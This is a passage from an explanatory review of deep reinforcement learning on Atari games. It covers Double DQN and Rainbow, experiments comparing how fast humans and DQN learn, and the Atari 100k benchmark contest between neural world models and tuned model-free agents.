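In the first test, Double DQN did better than DQN on average. It scored higher on 30 games and lower on 18, and both scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Some differences were large. Scores rose from 233% to 617% on *Road Runner* and from 70% to 180% on *Asterix*, but fell from 63% to 21% on *Centipede* and from 32% to 8% on *Venture*.

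### The overestimation that remains

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, measured overestimation again on 57 games, using a tuned Double DQN, a more recent training procedure and sticky actions. Double DQN still overestimated action values on every game except *Montezuma's Revenge*. They attribute the overestimation to the correlation between the target network and the network it copies.

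Their alternative, Deep Double Q-learning, is closer to the 2010 method. It trains two sets of Q-values, each of which scores the actions that the other picks, and draws separate batches from the replay memory for each. The two sets share all but the last layer of a single network, so both use the same learned features. Deep Double Q-learning outperformed Double DQN on 47 of the 57 games and reduced overestimation on 42. Its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, was 31% higher. It also made half as many updates, but that does not explain the gain, because Double DQN did not improve when the researchers halved its updates.

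Separating the two sets of Q-values further reduced overestimation but did not improve play. With two entirely separate networks, the values were often too low, and the gain over Double DQN shrank to 23%. Giving each network its own replay memory lowered the estimates again and made play substantially worse. Sharing layers and data probably helps each set of Q-values learn a better description of the screen, and this can outweigh the harm from sharing errors.

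In *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) note that all the actions in a state often have similar values. They add a final layer with no trainable weights, so that an update to one action also changes the values of the others. This raised DQN's overall performance on 57 games and greatly reduced its overestimation.

### Rainbow and its successors

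By 2017 researchers had published many separate improvements to DQN. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six of them in one agent:

| Component | What it changes in DQN |
|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | Picks the next action with one network and scores it with the other |
| Prioritised replay | Replays transitions more often when the network predicted them badly |
| Multi-step targets | Adds up the rewards of three steps before using an estimate |
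| Dueling network | Estimates the value of the state separately from the advantage of each action |
| Distributional learning | Predicts the probabilities of different returns instead of only their average |
| Noisy layers | Replaces epsilon-greedy exploration with random noise in the network, which training can turn down |

The corridor shows why multi-step targets speed up learning. With three-step targets, the first walk to the exit would set the values of cells 3, 4 and 5, while the one-step rule sets only the value of cell 5.

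On 57 games with idle-move starts, Rainbow's median score was 223%, against 117% for Double DQN and 79% for DQN. It matched DQN's final median after 7 million frames instead of 200 million. Seven million frames is still about 32 hours of play, and researchers later retuned Rainbow for tests that allow only two hours.

Hessel and colleagues also removed one component of Rainbow at a time. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step targets caused the largest drops, while removing double Q-learning made little difference to the median score. The likely reason is that Rainbow's distributional part can represent only returns between −10 and 10. Actual returns were often higher than 10, so the agent underestimated them with or without the correction. Hessel and colleagues suspect that double Q-learning would matter more with a wider range.

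*Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) extended this line of agents with six more components to produce BTR. A larger image-processing network helped most. On 60 games after 200 million frames, counting each agent's best test score during training, the interquartile means were 77% for DQN, 185% for Rainbow and 736% for BTR. MEME and DreamerV3 both reached about 960%, but they need far more computation. BTR trains in under 12 hours on a high-end desktop PC. It no longer uses the double target, because its own target averages over the next actions instead of taking the highest.

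In December 2025, *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* reported that adding a form of memory that takes little compute raised BTR's interquartile mean by a further 35.6%. DQN receives only the last four frames, while this version, BTR + RISE, also receives a compressed record of the last 160.

More computation and better networks have not solved the games with rare rewards. BTR scored 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 100 on *Private Eye*, where Rainbow scored 21,353 and the human reference is 69,571. Clark and colleagues attribute these low scores to the lack of any component designed for exploration.

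*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (October 2026) describes Wayfarer, an agent that combines Rainbow's parts, including the double target, with skills it learns for itself. Each skill is a course of action lasting many steps, and training rewards skills for moving between parts of the game that ordinary play rarely connects. Reaching the first key in *Montezuma's Revenge* takes about 70 single actions but only a handful of skills. On ten hard games, Wayfarer beat Rainbow and roughly matched DreamerV3, with a median of 69%. With half the usual training, its median was 2.5 times that of a version without the skills. Wayfarer made these gains without planning with a model of the game, but none of the agents scored above zero on *Pitfall!*.

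### Why Double DQN became a common baseline

Double DQN is easy to add to a working DQN, since it changes one term and needs no extra network or weights. Code is also easy to obtain, since DeepMind has published reference code for the DQN family in DQN Zoo, and Nagarajan and colleagues built their Double DQN on PFRL, another public library. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents Double DQN as the fix for overestimation. Readers therefore know roughly what a Double DQN score means, and researchers who use it as a baseline avoid the objection that they beat an agent with a known fault.

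Training time is a weaker reason to choose Double DQN over Rainbow. Hessel and colleagues found that a full run took about ten days for every variant they tested, with less than 20% difference between them. Rainbow does have more parts to implement and more settings to tune, which matters to a researcher who moves it to an unfamiliar game. But Double DQN is a weaker baseline, so a world model that beats it by a wide margin may have a much smaller lead over a modern trial-and-error learner.

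The correction makes the Q-values more accurate, but Double DQN still cannot predict the next screen, does not represent a key or a skull as an object, and explores by the same random moves as DQN. When van Hasselt and colleagues started the agents from a human expert's positions in *Montezuma's Revenge*, DQN scored 50, Double DQN 30 and the tuned version 42, compared with 25 for random play and 4,182 for the human. The correction makes little difference here because an agent that finds almost no reward has little to overestimate.

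Double DQN also does not help at the very start of learning. In Nagarajan and colleagues' version, the agent plays 50,000 steps, almost an hour at normal speed, before first updating its network. A comparison over a shorter period would measure an untrained network making mostly random moves.

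## People and DQN on the same games: how much is prior knowledge?

A person who starts a new Atari game usually grasps the basics within a few minutes, long before Double DQN would make its first update. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) turned this contrast into a challenge for machine learning based on *Frostbite*, a game on which DQN had performed particularly poorly.

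### The Frostbite challenge

In *Frostbite* the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes that drift left and right. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue. Fish are worth extra points, while the water, geese and polar bears are dangerous. Once the igloo is complete, the player has to reach it before the temperature runs out. The player gets points for landing on each white floe, so rewards are much easier to find than in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but finishing a level still requires long-term planning.

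DQN scored 328 on *Frostbite* after 926 hours of play, and DeepMind's tester averaged 4,335 after about two. Improved versions of DQN did much better in the end. One with prioritised replay reached 83% of the tester's score, and another that also shared its weights more efficiently reached 96%. They needed a lot of play to get there, though. The first of them had 46% of the tester's score after 231 hours, 19% after 116 hours and less than 3.5% after two. (These are plain fractions of the tester's score, so random play gets about 1.5% instead of zero.)

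Ullman and Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the essay, then tried the game after each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Ullman scored 3,520 after roughly five minutes of practice and 7,810 after fifteen. Tenenbaum scored 4,060 after five minutes and 6,710 after no more than twenty. DQN's 926 hours are about 2,800 times as long as Tenenbaum's twenty minutes. They acknowledge that the experiment was informal, and it compares single sessions by two people who study human learning with a tester's average over 30 sessions.

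Lake and colleagues also list goals that a *Frostbite* player could adopt on request, such as getting the lowest possible score, getting as close as possible to 300 points without going over, beating a friend by a narrow margin, or touching every ice floe exactly once. A network trained to maximise the score would need substantial retraining for each of these. The five-cell corridor shows why. Suppose the goal changes from reaching the exit to stopping in cell 3. A record of where each move leads is still accurate, so an agent can use it to plan the new route at once. But the Q-table still ranks "right" highest in cell 3, because its entries give the value of moves only for the old goal.

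The essay reports no test of its conjecture that people can switch goals like this with little or no practice, though the conjecture seems very plausible. Differences in starting knowledge explain this ability less easily than they explain learning speed, because the player has already learned the game. Even so, understanding "beat your friend, but only just" takes plenty of knowledge from outside the game.

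### Fifteen minutes of play

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) ran a larger experiment in *Human Learning in Atari*. They recruited 127 people online, assigned each a game they had never played, and asked them to play for at least 15 minutes. The players knew which keys they could use and had to work out the rest. People beat Double DQN's final score on two of the games, *Frostbite* and *Venture*, and fell short of it on the other two, *Amidar* and *Star Gunner*. The researchers took the Double DQN scores at 46, 115 and 920 hours of play from published learning curves for a version with prioritised replay.

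People did better than random play within the first minute. Within a few minutes, they passed the scores that Double DQN had reached after 115 hours on all four games, including the two where it eventually outscores people. They also reached the level of DeepMind's tester within 15 minutes on every game except *Amidar*. The method somewhat favors people, because each point on the human curves is a player's best score so far, while the tester's score is an average. Tsividis and colleagues also acknowledge that people start with a working visual system, while the network has to learn one from scratch.

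They then varied what *Frostbite* players knew at the start. One group saw a version in which birds, fish, crabs and clams were blurred into generic shapes. A second watched an 86-second video of somebody else's game. A third read the original instruction manual, which explains the objects and the aim.

| Group | Players | Average score in first episode | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
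| Ordinary game | 71 | 356 | 167–545 |
| Blurred animals | 63 | 417 | 216–618 |
| Watched another player | 72 | 1,144 | 683–1,605 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144–2,552 |

Watching a demonstration or reading the manual helped about as much as five minutes of ordinary practice. The viewers might have copied what they saw, but the manual mostly describes objects and their roles, so its readers had to work out how to play from that description. Tsividis and colleagues take this as a hint that people build a model of the game and plan with it. Similarly, in *Language and Experience* (2025), an agent that started with the true rules solved most of its games in the first life. DQN cannot use a manual or a demonstration. In *Avoiding frostbite* (2017), a commentary on the essay by Lake and colleagues, Tessler, Goodman and Frank argue that human-like machines will have to learn from others.

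The blurring had no significant effect, and Tsividis and colleagues conclude that knowledge of particular things, such as birds or ice, contributes little to fast learning. They give more credit to general expectations, such as that the world consists of objects and that exploring them is useful. The test is fairly weak evidence for this, because the water, the floes and the igloo stayed sharp, and first-episode scores were already low, leaving little room for a drop. Knowing about birds is also no advantage in *Frostbite*, because its birds push the player around and real ones don't.

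### Redrawing a game to hide what players know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) removed prior knowledge much more thoroughly by redrawing a game's graphics without changing its rules or shortest solution. In a small pilot game, a robot has to climb past hazards to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 key inputs. With textures that hid what things were, another forty people took two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement learner needed about 4 million inputs for either version, about 1,300 times as many as people needed with the original graphics and about 600 times as many as they needed with the altered ones.

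The main experiment used a bigger game modelled on *Montezuma's Revenge*, with ladders, spikes, a pink enemy, a key and a door. The only reward came from reaching the door with the key. A separate group of 120 people played each version, knowing only that they should finish quickly using the arrow keys.

| Version of the game | Knowledge it hides | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
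| Original | None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need alternating left and right presses | How to use a ladder | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | What things are | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space has textures like those of platforms and ladders | What a player can stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures swapped, so that spikes look like ice cream and the key looks like spikes | What things are, with false clues added | 6.1 | 13.7 |
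| As the version with textured space, but every platform and ladder looks different | That similar things behave alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks cover the platforms, and most are decoys | Which things are objects at all | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues about objects removed together | All of the above except how to use a ladder | 20 | 40 |

Rotating the screen so that things fell sideways raised the time to about 3 minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys.

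The players' routes show how prior knowledge helped. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players did. People evidently use the picture of a key to guess where the reward is, which isn't in the rules of the game. The plain blocks still stood out from the background, so players could visit them one by one. Once decoys covered the platforms, players no longer knew where to look.

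In the version with every clue removed, players moved almost at random. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many of those who finished said they had relied on memorisation. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty, since it likely leaves out the people who quit.

To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to look at, Dubey and colleagues ran a reinforcement learner on redrawn versions of the small pilot game, because the main game was too hard for any learner they had. They used an agent with an added reward for curiosity, not DQN. Two methods without that reward got nowhere near a solution in 10 million steps. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the curious agent, but it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey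 and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which is built to treat similar-looking things alike.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, people saw a robot and a princess and walked straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward because it found, by chance, bonuses hidden in the empty space. Language models can make the same kind of mistake. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes how each further action reinforces a mistaken first interpretation of a game.

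### Different tasks or different learners?

These results suggest what a reviewer of the essay by Lake and colleagues had already concluded, that people and DQN are not really doing the same task. A person meets each new game after years of related problems, whereas DQN starts from nothing. On this view, the 2,800-fold gap on *Frostbite* mostly measures what people bring to the game and is weak evidence about whether they learn in a better way. Knoche (2026), in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, makes the case with learning to drive, where thirty hours of lessons come after "a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". He bases his argument partly on the masked games, but also gives separate weight to learned world models and the size of the brain.

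The masked games only partly support the objection. In the pilot, people made about 3,000 inputs a minute, so the learner's 4 million inputs are equivalent to about 22 hours of human play. People needed 20 minutes to finish a larger game with every visual clue about objects removed, so the learner took more than sixty times as long on an easier game. But those people still had some prior knowledge, such as that things fall, that the left arrow moves left and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues also built a masked version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, which they could hardly finish themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. Nobody has tested a person without any prior knowledge, so the experiment cannot show whether the remaining gap comes from the learning method.

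Lake and colleagues accept the objection and say it restates their own position. People never start from scratch, they write, "and that is the secret to their success". They want to explain what form this knowledge takes and how people use it to learn a new game in minutes. They propose that people understand the world in terms of objects, agents and causes, and build a causal model of each game from these. They leave open how much of this is inborn and how much is learned. The results of Dubey and colleagues fit this idea fairly well, since the clues whose absence hurt players most concern the things infants grasp earliest. Babies expect objects to hold together at about two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at around eighteen months or later.

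Lake and colleagues doubt that a conventional neural network would pick up the same knowledge even with enough experience of other games. Their evidence includes Actor-Mimic, a 2016 method that trained a network to imitate expert networks on 13 Atari games before it started on a new one. The network then needed one or two million frames to reach scores that might otherwise have taken four or five million. That is still between four and ten hours of play, against a few minutes for a person. However, 13 games are a tiny amount of experience compared with a childhood, so this result is only weak evidence that more experience wouldn't be enough.

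Steven Byrnes, whose views on the brain Knoche criticises, replied in the comments under the post. He agrees that it is unfair to compare thirty hours of lessons with billions of miles of driving data. He says a fair test would give a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books, then thirty hours at the wheel. He argues that no existing algorithm could learn to drive that way, so a difference in method remains even with equal experience. Knoche gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a learner with a neural world model, could match a human driver after about two years of varied driving. Nobody has run either experiment.

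### Changing one thing at a time

*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) comes closer to separating knowledge from method. It uses a vision-language model, a network pretrained on pictures and text, to look at frames from a game and help decide which experiences a reinforcement learner should replay most. One experiment used Dubey and colleagues' redrawing method, but only on the frames that the vision-language model saw. The game and the learner's own view of it stayed the same. The learner succeeded almost every time and learned fastest when the model saw normal pictures. Learning suffered when keys looked like lava and doors like boxes, or when abstract patterns replaced every object. Because only the pictures shown to the model changed, this is good evidence that knowing what things are can speed up trial-and-error learning without any change to the learning rule.

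*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) varied the learner instead. Its games identify objects only by colour, as do the games on which Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with Double DQN, so players cannot recognise a key by its shape. The study measured how far each agent's number of steps to a first win differed from the human pattern, on a logarithmic scale where zero is a perfect match. Double DQN scored 3.07 and EfficientZero V2 scored 3.22, counting its warm-up training, so learning a world model from scratch brought an agent no closer to people. EMPA, which starts with a hand-written vocabulary of objects and rules, scored 0.49, and most of the pretrained language models tested came closer still without such a vocabulary.

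EfficientZero V2's world model did help after the first win on a level. The agent then typically needed 40 steps to win again, compared with 32 for people and 189 for Double DQN. Built-in knowledge therefore seems to matter most for finding out how a game works, although EMPA's exploration and planning may also help.

Another way to test how much people rely on prior knowledge is to give them games that make most of it useless. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) argues that new games are the right test of how efficiently a learner builds a model. For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation made 135 games that make most prior knowledge useless. They contain no letters, pictures of real things or conventions like green for "go", so players can rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and things that pursue goals. The designers also check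 that a million random moves do not beat any level after the introductory one, while people can finish a whole game in about 20 minutes.

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played 25 of these games. In a quarter of the 144 recordings, players compared the game with something they already knew, such as the teleport pipes in *Mario*. But of the 1,425 times a player worked out a rule, only 57 (4%) came before the rule first took effect. The true share may be higher, since players don't voice every guess, and the recordings include only games that people won. Still, these players seem to have learned most of the specific rules during play, and to have used prior knowledge mainly to decide what kinds of rules to look for.

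## Atari with two hours of play: neural world models against a tuned DQN

DQN practised each Atari game for 926 hours, while people pick up a new one in minutes. Many researchers measure progress on this gap with *Atari 100k*, a test that allows an agent 100,000 steps on each of 26 games. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) introduced the test together with SimPLe, an agent that learns a neural world model. SimPLe beat Rainbow, then the leading descendant of DQN, by a wide margin. Within months, other researchers had tuned Rainbow for the short test and erased most of that margin.

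### One five-hundredth of the usual play

At four frames per agent step, the budget comes to 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours:

$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 4}{60} \approx 6{,}667 \text{ seconds} \approx 111 \text{ minutes}$$

DQN normally plays 200 million frames, 500 times as many as the test allows. With its normal settings, it would barely start learning in that time. After 100,000 steps its epsilon, the probability of choosing a move at random, would still be 0.91. Standard Rainbow waits 20,000 steps before its first update and then updates every fourth step, so it would make 20,000 updates in the test, compared with about 12.5 million in a full run.

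Kaiser and colleagues kept only games on which SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play within 100,000 steps. That rule excludes *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the test mostly measures how fast an agent learns where rewards are easy to find. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, objects that the rule also biases the test, because the games had to suit one of those two agents.

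### Practising inside a predicted game

SimPLe runs a loop of four steps:

1. The agent plays 6,400 steps of the real game, at first by choosing random moves, and stores what happened.
2. A neural network, the world model, learns from this record to predict the next screen and reward, given the last four screens and an action.
3. A second network, the policy, practises inside the world model for at least 800,000 simulated steps.
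4. The improved policy plays another 6,400 steps of the real game, and the loop returns to step 2.

After 15 rounds, SimPLe has used 102,400 real steps, or 114 minutes of play, and 15.2 million simulated steps. The policy learns through PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a trial-and-error method that adjusts the probability of each action directly. SimPLe therefore learns by trial and error, with nearly all of its practice in a simulator. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes this as the general appeal of world models, since the agent needs the real game only to build the model and its mistakes inside the model use up no real play.

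The world model has about 74 million weights and predicts every pixel of a 105 by 80 picture. Most of those pixels are background and could outweigh the few that matter, so training ignores a pixel once the network gives its correct value a probability above 97%. This helps the network learn more from small objects such as the ball in *Pong*. Errors also build up when the network predicts from its own predictions, so each practice run starts from a real stored screen and usually lasts only 50 steps, a little over three seconds of play.

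Some events depend on parts of the emulator's memory that the screen does not show. In *Kung Fu Master*, the screen looks the same each time the player clears it, but different opponents come next. A network that can make only one prediction from the same input tends to produce a blur of all the possible opponents. SimPLe's model first samples random bits and then renders one set of opponents sharply.

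The simulated games often contained errors. The ball in *Pong* or *Bowling* sometimes split in two, which did little harm to the policy. The tiny bullets in *Battle Zone* tended to disappear, which was a more serious error.

Kaiser and colleagues measured SimPLe's lead by counting the steps Rainbow needed to reach the same scores. Rainbow needed at least twice as many steps as SimPLe on more than half of the games, and more than ten times as many on *Freeway*. In *Freeway* a chicken scores only when it crosses a busy road, which a random player almost never manages. If SimPLe sees a few crossings, its policy can practise them many times in simulation.

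The lead over trial and error shrank with more play, and at 500,000 steps SimPLe was only level with PPO trained directly on the real game. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, reports that elsewhere too, learned models speed up early learning but model-free agents usually perform better in the end. Agents given a correct model can beat both, so the survey attributes this weaker final performance to errors in the learned models.

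### The same play with more updates

Kaiser and colleagues had spent considerable time tuning Rainbow, but for a million steps, ten times the budget of the test. Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, points to a bigger problem. Standard Rainbow updates its network once every four steps. SimPLe adds 800,000 simulated steps to every 6,400 real ones. If its policy also updated once every four steps, real or simulated, the number of updates per real step would be

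$$\frac{800{,}000 + 6{,}400}{6{,}400} \times \frac{1}{4} = 31.5$$

which is 126 times Rainbow's rate. SimPLe's advantage could come from this extra training and have nothing to do with prediction.

Two sets of experiments tested this by letting Rainbow train more on the same play. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) introduced *data-efficient Rainbow*, which updates after every step, starts learning after 1,600 steps, and adds up the rewards of 20 steps instead of three before it relies on an estimate of later rewards. Kielak's "overtrained" Rainbow makes eight updates per step.

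| Agent | Updates per step | Average uses of each stored transition | Games on which it beat SimPLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Rainbow | 0.25 | 8 | 0 of 26 |
| Data-efficient Rainbow | 1 | 32 | 17 of 26 |
| Overtrained Rainbow | 8 | 256 | 13 of 26 |

Data-efficient Rainbow reached SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and finished about 25% above it. But that comparison used SimPLe's lower scores from the first draft of its paper. Kaiser and colleagues later improved SimPLe and report that each of the two tuned Rainbows then scored higher than SimPLe on 13 games and lower on 13.

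A tie is still a poor result for the world model, because it takes much longer to train. The full version of SimPLe took more than three weeks to train on one game, while overtrained Rainbow took less than a day on eight processor cores. Overtrained Rainbow even beat SimPLe on its showcase game, *Freeway*, by 25.0 to 16.7. SimPLe won easily on some games, such as *Crazy Climber* (62,584 to 21,328) and *Pong* (12.8 to 1.3), and lost badly on others, such as *Bank Heist* (34 to 182).

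### A replay memory as a kind of model

Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected something like this result. For any move the agent has already made, a replay memory can supply the reward and the next state, as a world model would. In a deterministic game the stored reward and next state are exactly right, and *JEDI* (2026) notes that all the Atari 100k tasks are deterministic. A perfect learned model used only for moves the agent has already made will therefore supply the same training examples as the replay memory, and an imperfect model will supply worse ones. In the corridor, the simplest case, replaying five stored moves from last to first gave the same Q-values as planning with the notes.

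The argument applies only partly to SimPLe. Its practice runs start from stored screens, but the new policy then chooses its own actions and soon reaches situations the agent has never met. Kielak argues that simulated play cannot contain more real information than the real play the model learned from. That seems right, but a model can still get more out of that information if its built-in assumptions suit the game. For example, a network that has seen a ball bounce off one part of a wall may correctly predict a bounce off another. The 13–13 tie suggests that SimPLe gained little from such generalisation, or lost about as much through its errors.

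Combining stored states with a learned model can even make learning diverge. Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrate this with two states and no rewards at all, so the correct value of both states is 0. One weight, *w*, determines both estimates: *w* for state 1 and 2*w* for state 2. Now suppose that the memory contains only state 1 and that the model wrongly predicts a move from there to state 2. At γ = 0.99 the target for state 1 is 1.98*w*, and with a learning rate of 0.1 each update gives

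$$w + 0.1\,(1.98w - w) = 1.098\,w$$

After 50 updates the weight is about 107 times as large as at the start. If the agent had visited state 2, its memory would include that state, and updates there would pull *w* back down. Here state 2 occurs only in the predictions, so nothing corrects its value. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that uniform replay of whole episodes avoids this problem, at least when the estimates are linear in the features. They also stress that divergence can happen but doesn't have to, since SimPLe was stable enough to learn well.

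A model is most useful in situations that a replay memory does not cover. An agent facing a new screen can use a model to simulate several actions before it moves. The memory has no entry for that screen, and even for a familiar one it holds only the actions the agent took. Wrong predictions also do less harm when the model is used this way, because the agent does not train on them. If the model predicts a shortcut that does not exist, the agent looks for it, runs into a wall, and collects the experience that corrects the model. In a small maze of four rooms, van Hasselt and colleagues found that an agent finished episodes in fewer steps when it searched further ahead.

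A model can also run backwards, predicting which state and action led to the present state. If that prediction is wrong, the agent changes the value of a state that probably does not exist, whereas a wrong forward prediction makes the value of a real state less accurate. In the four-rooms maze, agents that planned backward learned faster than agents that planned forward, although the forward planners caught up later when the maze was deterministic. SimPLe does not use its model in either of these ways.

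### EfficientZero and BBF

EfficientZero searches ahead through a learned model of hidden states instead of pictures. It builds on MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plays Go, chess and Atari the same way. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that EfficientZero reached a median human-normalised score of 116% and a mean of 190% on Atari 100k. No earlier agent had beaten the human reference on both measures after two hours of play. EfficientZero outscored the human on 14 of the 26 games. DQN, with 500 times as much play, had a median of 96% and a mean of 220% on the same games.

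This success fits the prediction that models help most when an agent uses them to choose its moves, but it does not prove the prediction, because EfficientZero differs from Rainbow in much more than its search. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the approach to tasks with continuous controls.

BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") let trial-and-error learners catch up again in 2023. It still uses Q-learning with a replay memory and Double DQN's target, but its network has about 39 million weights, compared with DQN's 1.5 million or so. A network this large can easily overfit two hours of play, fitting the stored examples closely but doing badly on new screens. BBF therefore periodically resets its convolutional layers and lets them relearn from the replay memory. It also uses weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and works best with eight updates per step.

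BBF's network also learns to predict its own hidden states a few steps ahead. BBF still counts as model-free because it never plans with those predictions or trains on simulated play, but it learns some of what a world model learns. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists BBF's median as 92%, its mean as 225% and its interquartile mean as 104.5%.

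The most recent addition is MeanQ-BBF, which Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox introduced in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026). They trained five BBF networks side by side and used the average of their Q-values to pick and score the next action. Averaging reduces the errors that cause overestimation, so they could drop both Double DQN's correction and the target network. To save computing, they limited all their agents to two updates per step. Under that limit, BBF had an interquartile mean of 84% and MeanQ-BBF 96%, with MeanQ-BBF scoring higher on 15 of the 26 games. MeanQ-BBF used about eight times as much computing as BBF. A single BBF network roughly as large as the five combined used 14 times as much and reached only 72%, so adding weights alone did not help.

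### Better simulators and what they cost

Most neural world models on Atari still train a policy in simulation, as SimPLe did, but they differ in what they predict. DreamerV3 predicts a compact hidden state. IRIS turns each frame into a grid of tokens from a learned vocabulary of image pieces, then predicts the next tokens with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. STORM also uses a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages. This can preserve small details that other models lose.

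A typical fault of token models is that objects can double or vanish, because the models generate every piece of the picture afresh in each frame. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a step, ITC, that decides whether to copy each piece from the previous frame or generate a new one. ITC assumes that most things persist, and it doesn't change the network or its training. Adding it to Simulus, the leading token model on Atari 100k, raised the interquartile mean from 99% to 109%.

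The table shows these scores and the computing time for one run of one game. The world-model scores are the ones Kim and colleagues list. The times come from *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which reproduced the agents on a single RTX 3090 graphics card.

| Agent | Type | Interquartile mean | Computing per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | World model | 49% | 4–4.5 hours |
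| STORM | World model | 56% | 5–5.5 hours |
| DIAMOND | World model | 64% | 145–150 hours |
| Simulus | World model | 99% | 23–25 hours |
| Simulus with ITC | World model | 109% | Not reported |
| BBF, two updates per step | Trial and error | 84% | Not reported in hours |
| MeanQ-BBF, two updates per step | Trial and error | 96% | 8.1 times BBF |
| BBF, full version | Trial and error | 104.5% | Not reported in hours |

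The best world model in the table leads the best trial-and-error learner by less than five percentage points, and the two scores come from different papers. Kim and colleagues' comparison omits BBF and EfficientZero V2, so it does not settle which approach is ahead. Results also differ widely between games. In the scores that *NASDAQ* (2026) collects, DreamerV3 reached 20,300 on *Battle Zone* against 12,422 for an improved Rainbow, but 10 on *Breakout* against Rainbow's 14.

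Scores also do not closely follow computing time. DIAMOND takes more than 30 times as long as DreamerV3 and scores 15 points higher, while Simulus scores higher than DIAMOND in a sixth of the time. Running DIAMOND five times on each of the 26 games would take more than two years on one graphics card.

### Strong agents with weak models

A high score does not show that an agent has learned an accurate model. Lu and colleagues took the finished world models of five agents, froze them, and trained a new policy from scratch inside each one. If a model were a faithful copy of the game, the new policy should have played the real game about as well as the original. In *Pong*, where results run from −21 to 21, it did far worse:

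| Agent | Original policy | New policy, trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four agents took little enough compute to test on all 26 games, and for each of them the new policy did worse on at least 22 games. The frozen models also produced visible errors in *Pong*, where the ball disappeared, reversed direction in mid-air or behaved incorrectly at the paddle.

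Lu and colleagues suggest that these models may help mainly by supplying extra training data. During normal training, a model only has to produce plausible variations on what the agent is currently doing, and new real play keeps correcting it. If so, the agents are closer to trial-and-error learners than their name implies, which would help explain why a heavily trained Rainbow could match SimPLe.

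The evidence for this is mixed. When Lu and colleagues froze the models partway through training and kept training the policies, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse but Simulus did not. They also trained each agent only once. Some of the collapses look too extreme for the model alone to explain. STORM's new policy scored 0 on *Crazy Climber*, where random play earns about 10,800, so it had probably got stuck repeating a useless action.

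Lu and colleagues also gave extra weight to errors in the ball's pixels while training the models on *Pong*. This improved the new policies for four of the five models. With DIAMOND, the score rose from −9.6 to −1.0, still far from the maximum of 21. A person has to decide that the ball matters, and the researchers note that the method would not extend easily to rules that have no location on the screen.

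### Chance and the choice of average

Scores after two hours of play vary a lot from run to run, since a lucky early reward can decide a run's outcome. SimPLe's five runs on *Freeway* averaged 16.7 with a standard deviation of 15.7, because only some of them learned to cross the road. *NASDAQ* reports that the trial-and-error learner SPR averaged 180 on *Bank Heist* over five runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 34 to 432.

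In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues found that papers often ranked agents by a single number from a handful of runs, so some of the reported progress could be luck. EfficientZero's published scores, for example, are based on three training runs per game.

The usual averages also complicate the comparison because they rank the agents differently. DQN, with 500 times as much play, has a higher mean score than EfficientZero (220% to 190%) but a lower median (96% to 116%). The median is less affected by extreme scores, but with 26 games it depends only on the 13th and 14th ranked scores, so an agent could score zero on its 12 worst games without changing its median.

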